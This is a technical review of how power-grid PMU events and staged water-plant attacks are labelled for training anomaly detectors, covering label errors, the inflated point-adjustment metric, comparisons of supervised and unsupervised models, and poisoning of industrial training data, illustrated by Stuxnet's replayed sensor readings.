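The logged times were too coarse to label the measurements accurately. At 30 readings a second, a PMU produces 1,800 readings a minute, and a two-second event covers 60 of them. If a developer labelled the whole minute as a fault, 97% of those labels would be wrong. In Texas, where the log gave only the date, an event could be anywhere in that day's 2.6 million readings. Kezunovic and colleagues think that most of the times came from SCADA databases, whose clocks are less accurate than those of PMUs.

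Some entries also had no start or end time. Events in the data lasted from less than a second to several hours, so developers could not assume a standard length. Leao, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Big Data Processing for Power Grid Event Detection* that a recorded duration may describe the consequence of an event, such as a blackout, instead of the electrical disturbance.

The categories caused a different problem. Operators often log the cause of a line failure, such as wind, ice, a tree or an animal, so that they can prevent it from happening again. But all of these can cause the same short circuit, with the same pattern in the voltage, so the measurements may not contain the information a model needs to tell wind from trees.

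The laboratory translated the utilities' descriptions into a common scheme with a category, a cause and further details. For example, if a snake on a substation transformer caused a line outage, the entry would read "Line", "Animal", "Transformer". Staff avoided guessing at causes, so they recorded bad weather only if the utility had mentioned it, even when weather had caused several events around the same time. An entry without a weather label is therefore weak evidence that the weather was good.

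Other entries were incomplete or wrong. Of the 1,884 events in the Eastern log, 634 had no event type, and Kezunovic and colleagues found that the manually assigned labels could be "imprecise, incomplete, or totally wrong". Yuan and colleagues, who used the Western log, are more confident because system operators had checked the event types and times against records from protective relays. But Yuan and colleagues also had to search for the true start of each event, so the check cannot have made the times accurate to the second. The check is better evidence that the event types are correct, at least in the Western log.

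Most disturbances were not in the logs. Hart and colleagues ran a detector on the Eastern test data, and it found 264 of the 597 logged events (44%), along with 9,675 unlogged anomalies. Some of these anomalies were probably routine switching or sensor errors, but others looked like real events. One, on 7 June 2016, had the drop in frequency typical of a generator failure, and the team's classifier gave it a 93.5% probability of being one. Counting all 9,675 as false alarms would make the detector look much worse than it was.

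These gaps arise partly because a utility logs events in its own area, while its PMUs also pick up disturbances from its neighbours. Utilities are also unlikely to log a fault that clears without tripping any equipment. When a model is meant to learn from normal data, these unlisted events contaminate its training set. Hart and colleagues rated them 9 out of 10 for harm, the highest of the data problems they faced.

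### Errors in the measurements

The PMU readings also had faults. Hart and colleagues found that the most common defect affected about 25% of rows in Texas, 10% in the Eastern Interconnection and 2.5% in the Western. Daigle (2021), in *Machine Learning Guided Operational Intelligence From Synchrophasors*, ranked the three interconnections in the same order and called bad data "the biggest stumbling block" in applying machine learning to PMU measurements.

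Missing readings were the easiest defect to find. Yuan and colleagues report that only about 3% of the gaps were longer than ten readings, or a third of a second at 30 readings a second. Drawing a straight line across the gap is usually good enough for the shorter ones. Longer gaps need information from elsewhere. Daigle's team estimated missing values from other PMUs. This worked best when those PMUs' readings were closely correlated with the missing ones.

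Leao and colleagues found duplicate rows and overlapping files, which can make one event look like two and put copies of it in both the training and test data. Some PMUs also repeated an old value, which can look like an unusually calm period. Readings from others jumped by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because someone changed the units from kilovolts to volts.

Clock errors are harder to see. PMUs measure the voltage's phase angle, its position within a cycle that repeats 60 times a second. A clock that is wrong by one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 360° × 60 × 0.001 = 21.6°, while the voltage and frequency still look normal. Daigle's team corrected such errors by learning how the readings from different PMUs normally vary together and adjusting readings that did not fit the pattern. The method worked on simulated attacks on the satellite time signal. Biswas, Follum and colleagues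 (2022), in *Big Data Analysis of Synchrophasor Data*, caution that the method still needs testing on other causes of clock error, such as the leap seconds occasionally added to official time.

### Finding when an event began

Because PMUs share a satellite clock, a real disturbance should appear in many of them at the same moment. Yuan and colleagues used this to replace the logged times with more accurate ones:

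1. Take the readings from 60 seconds before the logged time to 120 seconds after it.
2. For each PMU, give every reading a score for how far it is from the median, relative to the usual spread, and find the moment with the lowest score. For voltage, this is the deepest dip.
3. Choose the moment that the largest number of PMUs have in common.
4. Keep the two-second window that contains it.

Suppose five PMUs have their lowest scores at 41.2, 41.2, 97.5, 41.2 and 12.0 seconds into the recording. The method chooses 41.2 seconds. The other two values, which could be sensor errors or small local disturbances, do not affect the result.

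The method can still choose the wrong event if two happen close together. The 9,675 unlisted anomalies in the Eastern test data occurred over about 26 weeks, or about 2.2 an hour. If they were spread evenly, a three-minute window would have about a 10% chance of containing one. The risk is probably higher in storms, when both logged and unlisted faults are more common.

Hart and colleagues also used anomalies to correct the logged times, and ignored an event if they found no anomaly close enough to its logged time. This gives cleaner labels but introduces selection bias, because the weakest events are the most likely to be left out.

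### Relabelling by signature and expert review

Once the times are right, engineers can replace a cause such as "wind" with a description of the electrical event. Biswas and colleagues summarise the patterns, or signatures, the teams used. When a large generator fails, frequency falls quickly across the whole interconnection and recovers over seconds or minutes. In a short circuit, voltage drops suddenly and current rises sharply, and voltage returns to normal within 0.1 to 2 seconds. If the fault trips the line, that line's current then falls to zero.

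Checking thousands of events one by one is slow, so the Siemens team first used a clustering program to group events with similar readings. Experts looked at examples from each group and labeled the whole group if its pattern was distinct. They could label hundreds of events with one decision, but a mistake would affect all of them. The teams found it very hard to tell line trips from transformer trips by their signatures, so a group could easily contain both.

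Kezunovic and colleagues tested how much expert review was worthwhile. An expert inspected the Western data and corrected the labels, and the team trained neural networks on the corrected data. Two months of inspected data gave satisfactory results, and eight months or more gave better ones but required much more work. Networks trained on 2016 data identified the type of event in 2017 data with 89% to 94% accuracy.

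An expert who labels events from PMU traces uses the same evidence as the model. If a fault leaves no clear trace, both will miss it, and the model's score will not drop. Relay records or repair reports would be a more independent check.

### Spreading a few labels over many events

Semi-supervised learning can reduce the amount of expert work further. In label spreading, a program treats each event as a point in a graph and links it to similar events. Labels then spread along the links, with more weight given to closer matches. Taghipourbazargani, Sankar and Kosut (2023), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach for Power System Event Identification*, define the similarity of two events as

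similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where distance measures how much their features differ and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical events have a similarity of 1.

In an example graph of four events, an expert has labelled event 1 as a line fault and event 4 as a generator failure. Events 2 and 3 have no label. The similarity is 0.40 between events 1 and 2, 0.40 between events 2 and 3, and 0.05 between events 3 and 4. To keep the sums short, the example ignores similarities below 0.05, such as the 0.03 between events 1 and 3.

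The program first adjusts each link so that events with many close neighbours do not dominate. It divides the similarity by the square root of the product of the two events' totals, where an event's total is the sum of its links. The totals are 0.40, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.05, which gives:

- events 1 and 2: 0.40 / √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.71
- events 2 and 3: 0.40 / √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.67
- events 3 and 4: 0.05 / √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.33

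With only two types of event, one score is enough: +1 for a line fault, −1 for a generator failure and 0 for unknown. In each round, every event gets a new score:

new score = α × (sum of adjusted link × neighbour's score) + (1 − α) × original label

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count compared with the original label. With α = 0.8, event 2 scores 0.8 × 0.71 × 1 = 0.57 after the first round, and event 3 scores 0.8 × 0.33 × (−1) = −0.27.

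| Round | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Final | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.18 |

The scores swing back and forth before they settle. Event 3 ends up labelled as a line fault because that label reached it through event 2, even though the labelled event most similar to it is the generator failure. The method uses unlabelled events such as event 2 as evidence that other events, here 1 and 3, may belong to the same group.

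The label for event 3 depends on the choice of α, however. With α = 0.5, its score settles at −0.02 and it is labelled a generator failure. If the expert had mistakenly labelled event 1 as a generator failure, the error would also have spread to events 2 and 3.

Taghipourbazargani and colleagues compared label spreading with other methods on a simulated 500-bus grid based on South Carolina. They simulated 1,827 events: 500 losses of load, 500 losses of generation, 500 line trips and 327 short circuits at buses. They placed PMUs at 95 randomly chosen buses and recorded the ten seconds after each event. The features were the frequency of the resulting oscillations, how quickly they died away, and how strongly they appeared at the most affected PMUs.

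The methods received only 24 labelled events and up to 1,620 unlabelled ones, to which they spread the labels. The team then trained a classifier on the original and spread labels and tested it on events held back from training. They repeated this with many different sets of 24 labelled events. To see how each method performed with an unfavourable set, they looked mainly at its 5th-percentile AUC, the score it exceeded in 95% of runs.

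Label spreading did best, and its results improved as the team added unlabelled events. Self-training, in which a model labels new events and then trains on those labels, did not reliably improve with more data. Its early mistakes became training labels, which led to further mistakes.

The simulation avoided several problems found in real logs. The team knew exactly when each event began, and all 24 labels were correct. They also required each of the four event types to make up at least a fifth of the labels, which guaranteed at least five examples of each. Real logs are much less balanced. In one set of 1,027 Eastern events, 84 were generator failures, so a random sample of 24 would contain about two.

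### What the classifiers achieved

The teams' results differ widely, partly because they tested their models on different selections of events.

| Team | Data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Western | random 20% of about 4,800 events and as many normal windows | 94.6% accuracy |
| Kezunovic and colleagues | Western | trained on 2016, tested on 2017 | AUC of 83% for detecting faults |
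| Hart and colleagues | Eastern | all 597 logged events in the test period | 44% detected |

Yuan and colleagues converted each two-second trace into an image showing how often the signal moves from one level to another, then classified the images with a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images. On readings from individual PMUs, the network correctly classified 99.5% of normal traces but misclassified 8.3% of line outages as transformer outages. When the team combined the PMUs to give one answer per event, accuracy was 91.1%. It fell to around 80% when 10% of the readings were missing.

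Shi, Foggo and Yu (2020), in *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading*, also used a convolutional network, but gave it the readings from 179 Eastern PMUs at once. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring rows of a picture. Here each row was a PMU, and anonymisation had left the rows in random order. The team therefore rearranged them to make this sum as small as possible:

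sum over all pairs of PMUs of correlation × (difference in position)²

A highly correlated pair of PMUs adds a lot to the sum if its rows are far apart, so the best order puts similar PMUs together. Reordering the PMUs this way raised the F1 score for periods with no event from 88.5% to 92.8%. A further change to the training method raised it to 95.0%. The final F1 scores for line, generator and oscillation events were 97.0%, 93.1% and 97.2%.

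Shi and colleagues kept training and test events separate, which makes these scores more credible. But they had only 120 periods with no event, and about 24 would have been in the test set, too few to show how often the model would raise a false alarm over months of normal operation. To balance the classes, they also cut nine overlapping 12-second clips from each generator event. This trained the model to recognize events that begin anywhere in a clip, but the clips still came from only 84 generator failures.

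The General Electric results depended heavily on the choice of test events. On selected events from the training period, Hart and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 78 of 79 line events (99%). In the test period, their system had to detect events before classifying them. It detected 217 of 384 logged line events and correctly identified 196, or 51% of those logged. It correctly identified 16 of 41 generator events (39%). Some of the missed events may have been too far from any PMU to detect, so the 51% may partly reflect where the PMUs were placed. Even so, an operator with the same PMUs and logs could expect a result closer to 51% than to 99%.

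Leao and colleagues reported perfect accuracy in detecting short circuits, but they had only 29 positive examples. Yao and colleagues' calculation requires about twice that many for a 5% limit on missed faults.

Daigle's team found that deep learning performed about as well as simpler models whose inputs engineers had designed. The deep networks were more flexible but less predictable.

### Generated events and unfamiliar ones

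Utilities rarely release PMU data, so Foggo, Yamashita and Yu (2022) created *pmuBAGE*, a public set of almost 1,000 artificial events. They started from 620 voltage events and 84 frequency events in the Eastern data and separated each event into signatures and participation factors. A signature is a pattern over time that all the PMUs share, and a participation factor is the strength of that pattern at one PMU. If voltage dips by 10 units in the signature, a PMU with a participation factor of 0.3 shows a dip of 3 units.

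The participation factors could reveal something about individual PMUs, so the team generated new ones and combined them with the real signatures. They then trained one model on artificial events and another on real events to tell voltage events from frequency events. When tested on real events, the first model was 94.3% accurate and the second 99.8%, though their F1 scores were almost equal, at 94.2% and 94.4%. The test was fairly easy because the two types look very different and always answering "voltage" would be right 88% of the time. It does not show whether artificial events could be used to train a model to tell line trips from transformer trips.

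Foggo and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic events are more alike than real ones, and that some oscillations take too long to die away. Every signature also comes from a logged event, so the dataset cannot contain a kind of disturbance that operators never recorded. The team removed PMUs with missing readings and had experts check the start times, so a good score on pmuBAGE is weak evidence of how well a model would handle bad data or late labels.

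Simulation can supply examples of known event types that are rare in the field. Kezunovic and colleagues had too few recordings of some short circuits, such as those between two of a line's three conductors. Adding recordings simulated on a small generic grid to the real ones raised the accuracy of their fault-type classifier from 87.2% to 98.5%. But they placed the simulated PMUs close to the faults, while many real faults are far from any PMU. They also note that such a small grid cannot accurately represent disturbances that affect a whole power system.

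Classifiers have particular trouble with event types absent from their training data. A classifier with four possible answers will choose one of them for every event, and may do so with high confidence. Biswas and colleagues report that the teams found many disturbances that matched none of the known signatures, although many were small and perhaps of no interest to utilities. Hart and colleagues added a class called "operation" for routine switching. Kezunovic and colleagues also tried training a model only on normal data, which can flag an unfamiliar event without identifying its type.

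Developers can test whether a model recognizes unfamiliar types of events by leaving one known type, such as oscillations, out of the training data and counting how many of those events the model flags as unfamiliar. The result may not apply to a type that nobody has logged, since operators may have overlooked it because it resembles normal operation.

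## Water-treatment testbeds: labels made by staging attacks

Unlike the grid researchers, who had to work out what had happened from other people's logs, researchers with their own plant can attack it and note the time. iTrust, a cyber-security centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), has done this on two small working water plants, and many studies of attack detection use its recordings. Because the researchers caused every attack, they know when somebody was interfering with the plant. However, a detector that reads sensors needs labels showing when the plant was behaving abnormally, and those times often differ from the times of interference.

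### The plants and the attacks

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) cleans about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw-water storage to reverse osmosis. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its first public recording, from December 2015. The plant ran day and night for 11 days, and its data historian stored 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second. After seven days without attacks, the team launched 36 over the next four days by intercepting messages between the SCADA system and the controllers and changing the values in them.

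In one attack, the team switched off the pump that empties the raw-water tank and held the tank's reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The controller closes the inlet valve only at 800 mm, so the false reading could keep water flowing in until the tank overflowed.

For each attack, the team logged the start and end times, the components affected, the false value and the intended result. They used this log to label the rows by hand. Goh and colleagues argue that a real plant could not supply such accurate data, because its operators could only assume that a fault or attack had taken place.

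The second testbed, Water Distribution (WADI), represents the network that distributes water after treatment, with a supply grid, six consumer tanks and a system for returning excess water. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page describes 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks, recorded from 123 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). *DAICS*, by Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, reports that the attacks lasted between 2 and 30 minutes.

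Two other datasets rely more on simulation. HAI, from South Korea, connects real boiler, turbine and water-treatment rigs to a power-generation simulator. The BATADAL competition used a simulated water network called C-Town. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page lists one simulated year without attacks and about six months with several attacks. Only some of those attacks are labelled, and the labels are approximate. In this respect, BATADAL is closer to a real plant's records than SWaT is.

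### How many attacks there are

Published counts of the attacks in the 2015 SWaT recording differ. Goh and colleagues give 36, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page gives 41. The extra five probably had no effect on the physical process. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) count 35 in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, because two attacks followed each other without a break.

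The attacks were less varied than even a count of 35 suggests. One team designed them all for one plant and carried them out in four days, sometimes starting one ten minutes after the previous one. Of the 36 attacks that Goh and colleagues list, 26 each targeted a single sensor or actuator.

The attacks also differ greatly in length. Garg and colleagues report that one lasted 598 minutes and every other attack lasted less than 30 minutes. At one row a second, the long attack fills 35,880 rows. Zhong and colleagues count 54,621 attack rows in the whole recording, so about two thirds of them come from that one attack.

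WADI's labels have changed over time. In 2019, SUTD removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable and corrected the dates in its table of attacks. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly-detection research, lists two versions of the attack recording. Both have 17,280 rows, but one has 1,633 attack rows and the other has 918. Two studies that report results "on WADI" may therefore have used quite different labels.

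### Where the labels and the readings disagree

The attack on the raw-water tank lasted 12 minutes, from 18:30 to 18:42, but Goh and colleagues report that the readings took nearly two hours to settle. The 720 rows labelled as an attack are therefore followed by more than 6,000 disturbed rows labelled "normal". A detector that flags the recovery is penalised for false alarms, and a supervised model learns to classify the recovery as normal.

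The opposite error occurs at the start of some attacks. Garg and colleagues note that an attack's effect may take several minutes to appear, so the first rows labelled "attack" can look normal.

If an engineer moved the labels to match the visible disturbance, the labels would come from the same readings as the model's predictions. The same weakness arose when experts relabelled grid events from PMU traces.

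Some attacks leave no trace in the physical readings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that an attack may show up only in network traffic, only in physical measurements, or in both. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues found stretches of SWaT that are labeled as attacks but whose readings look normal. These labels correctly record when the plant was under attack, but they are label noise for a model that uses only sensor readings.

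The log also has errors. Garg and colleagues found that the start and end times of one labelled attack matched no entry in the published list, and that only 33 attacks had consistent labels for the component that caused the anomaly.

### Normal sessions that differ

Normal-only training assumes that the attack-free recording shows how the plant behaves whenever nobody is attacking it. The first seven days of SWaT only partly meet this assumption, because Goh and colleagues emptied all the tanks before they began, and the plant took five to six hours to fill. SUTD later explained that the first half hour also included draining a storage tank, which it regards as maintenance. It released a second version without that half hour, but most of the filling is still there.

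Abdelaty and colleagues found further differences between the normal rows of the training and test recordings:

- One chemical sensor in SWaT ranged from 153 to 236 millivolts in training and from 141 to 328 in the test.
- A backup pump was always off in training but sometimes ran in the test.
- A flow meter in WADI reached 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training and 3.3 in the test.

The documentation gives no reason for these changes. Abdelaty and colleagues assume the changes were harmless because they occurred outside the attacks. A detector trained only on normal data would probably still flag them.

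One remedy is to leave out the signals that changed. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) excludes two signals from SWaT and one from WADI. This can prevent false alarms, but the model then cannot directly detect an attack on the devices that produce those signals. If developers choose the signals by looking at the test recording, they use information that an operator would not have in advance. Abdelaty and colleagues instead update the model with small amounts of recent data, which works only if those data contain no unnoticed attack.

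SUTD recorded another 105 hours of both plants running without attacks in December 2023. This would be a good test of false alarms, but the staff set the flow to one of WADI's consumer tanks to zero throughout to avoid triggering a faulty sensor.

### Training on deliberately altered readings

A supervised detector needs many attacks to train on, and staging them by hand is slow. Wijaya, Aniche and Mathur (2020), in *Domain-Based Fuzzing for Supervised Learning of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, automated the staging for the first stage of SWaT. They divided the tank level into four ranges, the inflow into three and the inlet valve's position into two, which gives 24 combinations. A program wrote values from one combination into the controller's memory for 30 seconds, let the plant recover for 60 seconds, and moved on to the next combination.

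Three hours of attacks produced 120 windows of 90 seconds, about five for each combination. Normal operation for another 4.5 hours produced 180 normal windows. The team trained six supervised classifiers on 60% of the windows and tested them on the rest.

The best classifier, a collection of randomised decision trees called ExtraTrees, detected all 48 attack windows in the test and raised one false alarm in 72 normal windows. A one-class support vector machine, which learned only from normal windows, also detected all 48 attack windows, but its published scores imply 17 false alarms in the same 72 normal windows.

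The comparison probably overstates how well the supervised models detect attacks. All the normal windows come from 29 May 2019 and all the attack windows from 19 July. If a sensor had drifted or the water had changed in those seven weeks, a classifier could have separated the two days without detecting any attack. The random split also put almost every combination in both the training and test sets. With five windows per combination, the chance that all five landed in the test set is about 1% (0.4⁵). A harder test would include normal windows from July and hold some combinations back from training.

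Researchers can also learn little about physical damage from such short attacks. Wijaya and colleagues found that one minute was enough for the plant to recover, whereas it took nearly two hours after the 12-minute attack in 2015. A tank's true level barely changes in 30 seconds, so the classifiers probably learned to recognise forged values. Some forged values would be hard to spot in a single row. For example, two of the 24 combinations pair a normal level with either an open valve and flowing water or a closed valve and no flow, both of which occur in everyday operation.

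Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, introduced small errors into the controllers' code in a simulator of SWaT instead of altering the readings. They recorded how the simulated plant behaved and trained a classifier to separate these recordings from normal ones. The classifier detected 85% of 55 attacks, some of them on the network rather than the code. This is better evidence that a supervised model can recognise attacks unlike its training examples, though only in simulation. Wijaya and colleagues considered the method too slow for the physical plant because each altered program has to run for 30 minutes.

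Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, object that supervised detectors are limited to the attacks their developers thought to model. Automation makes it easier to cover the combinations on a list, but it doesn't remove this limit, because a person still has to write the list.

### Point adjustment

For years, most studies of SWaT and WADI scored detectors with point adjustment, a rule that makes weak detectors look excellent. If a detector flags any row of an attack, it gets credit for every row of that attack. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the rule to work by Xu and colleagues in 2018.

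*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that operators need to know whether the detector flagged the problem and that the number of times its score crossed the threshold matters little. This is reasonable for missed attacks, but the rule gives credit for whole attacks while still counting false alarms one row at a time.

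Suppose an attack covers steps 4 to 8 of a ten-step recording, and a detector flags steps 2 and 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | × | × | × | × | × | | |
| Flagged | | × | | | | × | | | | |
| After adjustment | | × | | × | × | × | × | × | | |

Before adjustment, one of the two flags is right (a precision of 50%) and the detector has found one of five attack steps (a recall of 20%), so F1 is 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags count as right, so the one false alarm lowers precision only to 83%. Recall is 100%, and F1 rises to 0.91.

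Long attacks make the effect extreme. Consider a program that ignores the readings and flags each row of SWaT's four attack days with a probability of 0.5%. Its chance of hitting an attack of L rows at least once is

1 − 0.995^L

The program is practically certain to hit the 598-minute attack. The other 34 events average about 550 rows, and the chance of hitting one of that length is 94%. After adjustment, about 53,400 of the 54,621 attack rows count as detected, with about 2,000 false alarms in 395,000 normal rows, which gives an F1 of about 0.97.

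Kim and colleagues found the same in practice. Random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, so an adjusted score of 0.95 on either testbed is no evidence that a detector works. Without adjustment, the random scores reached 0.216 and 0.109, about what a detector would get by flagging every row.

Several alternatives keep the practical idea but make random guessing less rewarding:

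- The composite F-score measures precision by row and recall by event. It gives the ten-step detector 0.67 and the random program about 0.2. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it when a warning at any time during an attack is soon enough.
- A delay limit gives credit only if the alarm comes within the first few steps. The ten-step detector, which raised its alarm on the third step of the attack, would fail a limit of two.
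- Kim and colleagues propose giving credit only when the detector has flagged at least K% of the attack. The ten-step detector flagged 20%, so it would get no extra credit at K = 50.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested replacements for point adjustment on six other collections of data. A single run of random guessing rarely scored well on any of them. But researchers often try many settings and report the best result, which makes some measures unreliable. When Lyu kept the best of three random runs, affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an event, scored random guessing nearly as high as the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Measures based on precision and recall were much more reliable, as was the K% rule.

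### Supervised models against models trained without labels

Zhong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attack labels are worth having, comparing 20 methods on five datasets, including SWaT, WADI and the PSM server data. They trained the supervised models on the first half of each labelled recording and the normal-only models on a separate recording believed to be free of attacks. They then tested every method on the second half of each labelled recording.

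The paper's own supervised model, STAND, is a small recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence. It scored 54.7 averaged over all five datasets and six measures. The best model trained without attack labels, a recurrent network called LSTM, scored 47.1, and principal component analysis (PCA) scored 44.3. The supervised methods averaged 43.7, so labels alone did not guarantee an advantage over PCA.

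The results differ between the two water testbeds. The table averages the six measures for some of the methods.

| Method | Attack labels used in training | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAND | yes | 67.6 | 51.8 |
| Random forest | yes | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| ExtraTrees | yes | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Autoencoder | no | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| LSTM | no | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| PCA | no | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| Random guessing | no | 23.6 | 24.8 |

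STAND scored slightly below LSTM on WADI, although Zhong and colleagues credit it with "notable advantages on SWaT and WADI". A different supervised method came first on each testbed. The test half of WADI contains only six events, so detecting one more or one fewer could change the order. The test half of SWaT contains 14, but the 598-minute attack accounts for about 84% of its attack rows.

The choice of measures matters too. Random guessing scored 69.4 for affiliation F1 on SWaT, about 90% of STAND's score, while LSTM scored 12.3.

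A second experiment gives clearer evidence that labels help. Zhong and colleagues trained the same type of network twice, once to rebuild its input without labels and once to classify labelled rows. The average AUC across the five datasets was 61.2 without labels and 80.9 with them. Plots of the SWaT scores also suggest that labels help. LSTM responded mainly to the long attack and missed most of the others, while STAND detected several of the shorter ones.

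The plots also show STAND's score dropping as soon as an attack label ends, while the score of one model trained without labels took thousands of seconds to fall. Zhong and colleagues consider the quick drop a strength. But if the plant was still recovering, the slower model may have been partly right, and STAND may have learned when the experimenters stopped the attack.

STAND also processes each window in both directions, so it needs readings from after the moment it is evaluating. A version that uses only past readings, as a live alarm must, averaged 60.7 on SWaT and 43.7 on WADI, where PCA scored higher.

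### How many labelled attacks are enough

Zhong and colleagues base their reported break-even of five to seven labelled events on a single measure, CCE, which they developed themselves. CCE rewards scores that are certain and consistent. A classifier trained to label data as "attack" or "normal" tends to produce such scores, so CCE probably favours it.

Even on CCE, the result for SWaT is uncertain. STAND scored 16.7 with 7 events and 30.6 with 15, while LSTM scored 38.1 in the main comparison without any attack labels. The two experiments may have tested on different parts of the recording, but the gap is large.

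The average of all six measures puts the break-even point much later, as the earlier comparison with PCA on PSM showed. The table adds CATCH, a large network trained only on normal data:

| Labelled events in training | STAND | PCA | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| 23 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| 35 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 43.4 |

With 12 events, STAND did worse than both alternatives. Zhong and colleagues still describe it as outperforming deep models at that point, because its average rank across the six measures was better than CATCH's (3.0 against 3.8). PCA's average rank was better still, at 2.2. STAND matched CATCH at 23 events and did better than both alternatives only at 35.

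Operators of a plant with seven labelled faults should therefore not expect a supervised model to beat PCA. With 20 or 30, a supervised model is worth trying. Such labels may be harder to get from existing records than Zhong and colleagues expect, since the US grid teams had to repair their records first.

### Scattered errors and errors in blocks

The experiments above used the labels as published, but Zhong and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping up to 10% of the PSM training labels. STAND's performance changed little. Its F1 stayed between 19.0 and 23.5, compared with 15.3 for CATCH.

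They then relabelled continuous blocks of normal rows as faults, as might happen if someone logged a maintenance period as a breakdown. This did more harm. Once the false blocks made up about 3% to 5% of the training rows, STAND located events less accurately than CATCH, as measured by a bias-corrected affiliation F1. STAND still led on CCE and ranking measures when the false blocks made up as much as 10% of the rows. The greater harm from blocks fits the earlier example of the 200-minute maintenance test, where the errors shared a pattern that a model could learn.

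These results may not apply to a water plant. PSM comes from computer servers, and about 25% of its training rows are faulty. After 10% of the labels are flipped, three quarters of the fault labels are still right. If only 1% of rows were faulty, the same error rate would leave 8% of the fault labels right. In the experiment with blocks, Zhong and colleagues tested only false faults. They did not test labels that miss whole faults, which is the more common error in operating records.

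### What testbed results predict for a working plant

Most published scores are based on a better threshold than an operator could choose. *Position* reports the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test data, as do Zhong and colleagues. An operator has to set the threshold before an attack, usually without examples of past attacks to base it on.

Small tests also give poor estimates of how often a detector raises false alarms. Wijaya and colleagues tested on 72 normal windows, which cover only 1.8 hours of operation. ExtraTrees raised one false alarm in that time, which would mean about 13 a day from the first of six treatment stages. Their random forest raised none, but with so few windows its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%, or about 39 a day.

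Real attackers may also be harder to detect. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that the SWaT attackers usually didn't try to hide their actions. When they switched a pump, for example, the historian recorded its new state. An intruder who also forged that state would leave less evidence. SUTD has since run exercises, described on its *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* page, in which outsiders attack SWaT while researchers and companies test their detectors live. This is a fairer test than the 2015 recording because the developers don't know the attacks in advance.

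A poor result on a testbed is more informative than a good one. If a detector misses obvious attacks on a small plant with steady operation, and the labels for those attacks are sound, it is unlikely to find subtle ones in a larger plant where demand, staff and equipment change. A detector that does well has learned the tanks and set points of SWaT, and operators of another plant would have to retrain it on their own data. They could record normal operation, but Wijaya and colleagues accept that staging attacks on working water plants or power grids is not an option.

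## Tampering: when an intruder has shaped the training data

Operators who cannot stage attacks can still train a detector on recordings of normal operation. These recordings are sound training data only if nobody was interfering with the plant or its records at the time, and operators may discover an intruder only months later, if at all.

Intruders can affect training data in four ways:

- Malware sends false readings to the operators, and the historian stores them as true.
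- An intruder is inside the network, perhaps doing very little, while the utility records its "normal" data.
- Someone who controls a sensor shifts its readings slowly, so that a detector that retrains on recent data learns to accept them.
- Someone changes the labels or the event logs.

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. This includes slowly shifting readings to mislead a detector and changing labels for the same purpose. Attackers usually send false readings to deceive operators, but a model trained on the archived readings still learns from them.

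### Stuxnet and false readings

Stuxnet was malware built to break centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions, the older of which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the plant's control program, its alarm software and the operators' screens. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, also found that this version stored 21 snapshots taken one second apart. They say it is unclear whether the attack succeeded.

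The later version changed the speed of the rotors. Langner found that it suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Because rotor speed is normally constant, the old values looked right. Many accounts instead say that this version replayed readings too.

Any historian that took its data from these controllers would have stored the false values as healthy operation. This would do little harm to a normal-only detector, because the replayed readings came from healthy operation. It would do more harm to a model that predicts failures. Langner thinks the attackers wanted high pressure to wear the rotors out early, not necessarily to break them during the attack. The archive would then show normal pressure before a centrifuge broke, and a model would learn that pressure does not predict failure.

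Checking the maintenance log would probably not have corrected the mistake, because staff had good reason to record a sabotaged centrifuge as an ordinary breakdown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites failure rates of up to 10% a year at the plant. At the top rate, six groups of 164 centrifuges would have about 98 failures a year, or nearly two a week.

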